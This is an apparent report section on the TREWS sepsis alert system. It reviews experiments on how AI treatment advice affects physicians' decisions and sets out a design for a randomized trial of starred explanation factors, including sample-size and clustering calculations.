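The most recent large experiment varied how AI advice was presented but did not test explanations. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, randomly assigned 228 US critical care physicians to one of three formats for the advice. Each physician chose treatments for four to six difficult written cases, one of them without AI advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Suchi Saria, whose company sells TREWS, is a co-author.

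| Advice shown | Decisions the experts rated best |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but no format led to significantly different results from no advice. The recommendations were often poor, and physicians who always followed them would have made the best choice only 31.8% of the time. Many physicians improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a similar treatment.

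The experiment is a reason not to judge the TREWS display only by whether clinicians accept the advice. A star might lead a physician to repeat a lactate test, find a normal result and dismiss the alert. The star would have improved that decision, but the TREWS data would show only a dismissal. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose studying each piece of information on a screen as a separate influence on reasoning. They observed 25 physicians thinking aloud about complex sepsis cases and found that different kinds of information had different effects, such as resolving a contradiction or bringing an alternative to mind.

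### From written cases to a working ward

Written cases probably exaggerate how much attention clinicians would pay to factors on a ward, because participants have agreed to take part, the explanation is in front of them, and no other patient is waiting. Henry and colleagues make a similar point in the preprint, saying that simulations can't reproduce the competing demands of a hospital. If factors have little influence on a doctor considering one case at a computer, they are unlikely to have much more influence on a doctor with a dozen patients.

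Written cases are a much poorer test of whether the factors guide clinicians to a useful bedside check, because clinicians cannot examine the patient. In the 2023 think-aloud study by Sivaraman and colleagues, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would next want to do so, for example by raising the legs to see how blood flow responded. An explanation that helped only by prompting a doctor to examine the patient would appear useless in such an experiment.

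In most of the sepsis experiments, intensive care doctors also had a different decision to make. They chose a treatment for a patient already known to have sepsis, while clinicians using TREWS decide whether the patient has sepsis at all. A physician can compare a starred temperature directly with that diagnosis, but it is little help in deciding how much fluid to give. Clinicians using TREWS also see the same kind of alert for months, long enough to learn which stars deserve attention or to stop noticing them.

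### A trial of the stars

A hospital group could test whether marking the most important factors with stars changes clinicians' decisions by randomly assigning units to one of two alert pages. Both pages would list the same measurements and values, but only one would have the stars. The model, alert threshold, probabilities and buttons would be identical. To test the effect of the list itself, the hospitals would need a third page without it, though clinicians using that page could still look up the results elsewhere in the chart.

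The trial should measure missed true cases and wrong confirmations together, because a more persuasive page would reduce one and increase the other. In the preprint's data, there were about 271 evaluated alerts on other patients for every 100 on patients with retrospective sepsis. The first row below uses the actual TREWS rates as a stand-in for a page without stars. The other rows show what might happen if the stars changed those rates by four percentage points or only saved time:

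| Effect of the stars | True cases not confirmed, out of 100 | Wrong confirmations, out of 271 | Share of confirmations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 69 | 51% |
| Alerts become more persuasive | 25 | 80 | 48% |
| Clinicians check better | 25 | 58 | 56% |
| Clinicians only save time | 29 | 69 | 51%, but sooner |

A trial that counted only missed cases would show the same improvement in the second and third rows. In the second row, however, providers catch four more true cases but also make 11 more wrong confirmations.

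The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose the stars reduce the share of true cases that providers dismiss from 29% to 25%, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size at the usual 5% significance level. The number of evaluated alerts on true cases needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.29 × 0.71 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.29 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,930

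The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The two groups together need about 3,860 such alerts. At the average alert rate in the preprint, the five Johns Hopkins hospitals would produce that many in about eight months. If the real fall were only two percentage points, the two groups together would need about 15,800.

The same trial would include roughly 5,200 evaluated alerts on other patients in each group. That is enough to detect a rise of about 2.4 percentage points in wrong confirmations, again with 80% power.

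These figures assume that responses to alerts are independent, but alerts in the same unit go to the same group of staff, who share habits. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of alerts per unit and ρ measures how alike responses within a unit are. With 40 units in each group and a ρ of 0.01, the required sample size almost doubles, to about 3,700 true-case alerts per group.

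Running the trial longer can't make up for having too few units. At an intracluster correlation (ρ) of 0.01, any number of alerts from one unit carries no more information than 100 independent alerts, so each group needs at least 20 units. At a ρ of 0.05, each group needs at least 97. This would be a problem at the five Johns Hopkins hospitals because most first alerts came from their emergency departments, which are too few to divide into two comparable groups.

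A better design would have each unit switch between the two pages every month or so, in random order. Researchers could then compare each emergency department with itself, which would remove many of the lasting differences between units. But clinicians might carry habits learned from the stars into the months without them, making the difference look smaller than it is.

Physicians who don't know which page a provider saw should judge whether each patient had sepsis at the time of the alert. The retrospective rules would not be a fair standard because they rely partly on clinicians' orders, which the stars might influence. Reviewing every chart would be expensive, but the physicians could review a random sample of confirmed, dismissed and unanswered alerts from both groups. The unanswered alerts matter because the stars could also change which alerts providers evaluate.

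The software should log when each user opens the page, how long it stays open and what the user clicks next. A log can't prove that anyone read a star, since the stars are visible as soon as the page opens. Hiding the factors behind a button would give a clearer record, but it would also change the display being tested. Researchers could instead have a few volunteers wear eye-tracking glasses, if the hospital can protect the privacy of patients and staff.

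Knowing how many providers look at the stars would help interpret a negative result. If only one provider in five looks at them, the share of true cases dismissed would have to fall by 20 percentage points among those providers to fall by four points overall. A trial might therefore find no difference because most providers never looked at the stars, even if the stars helped those who did.
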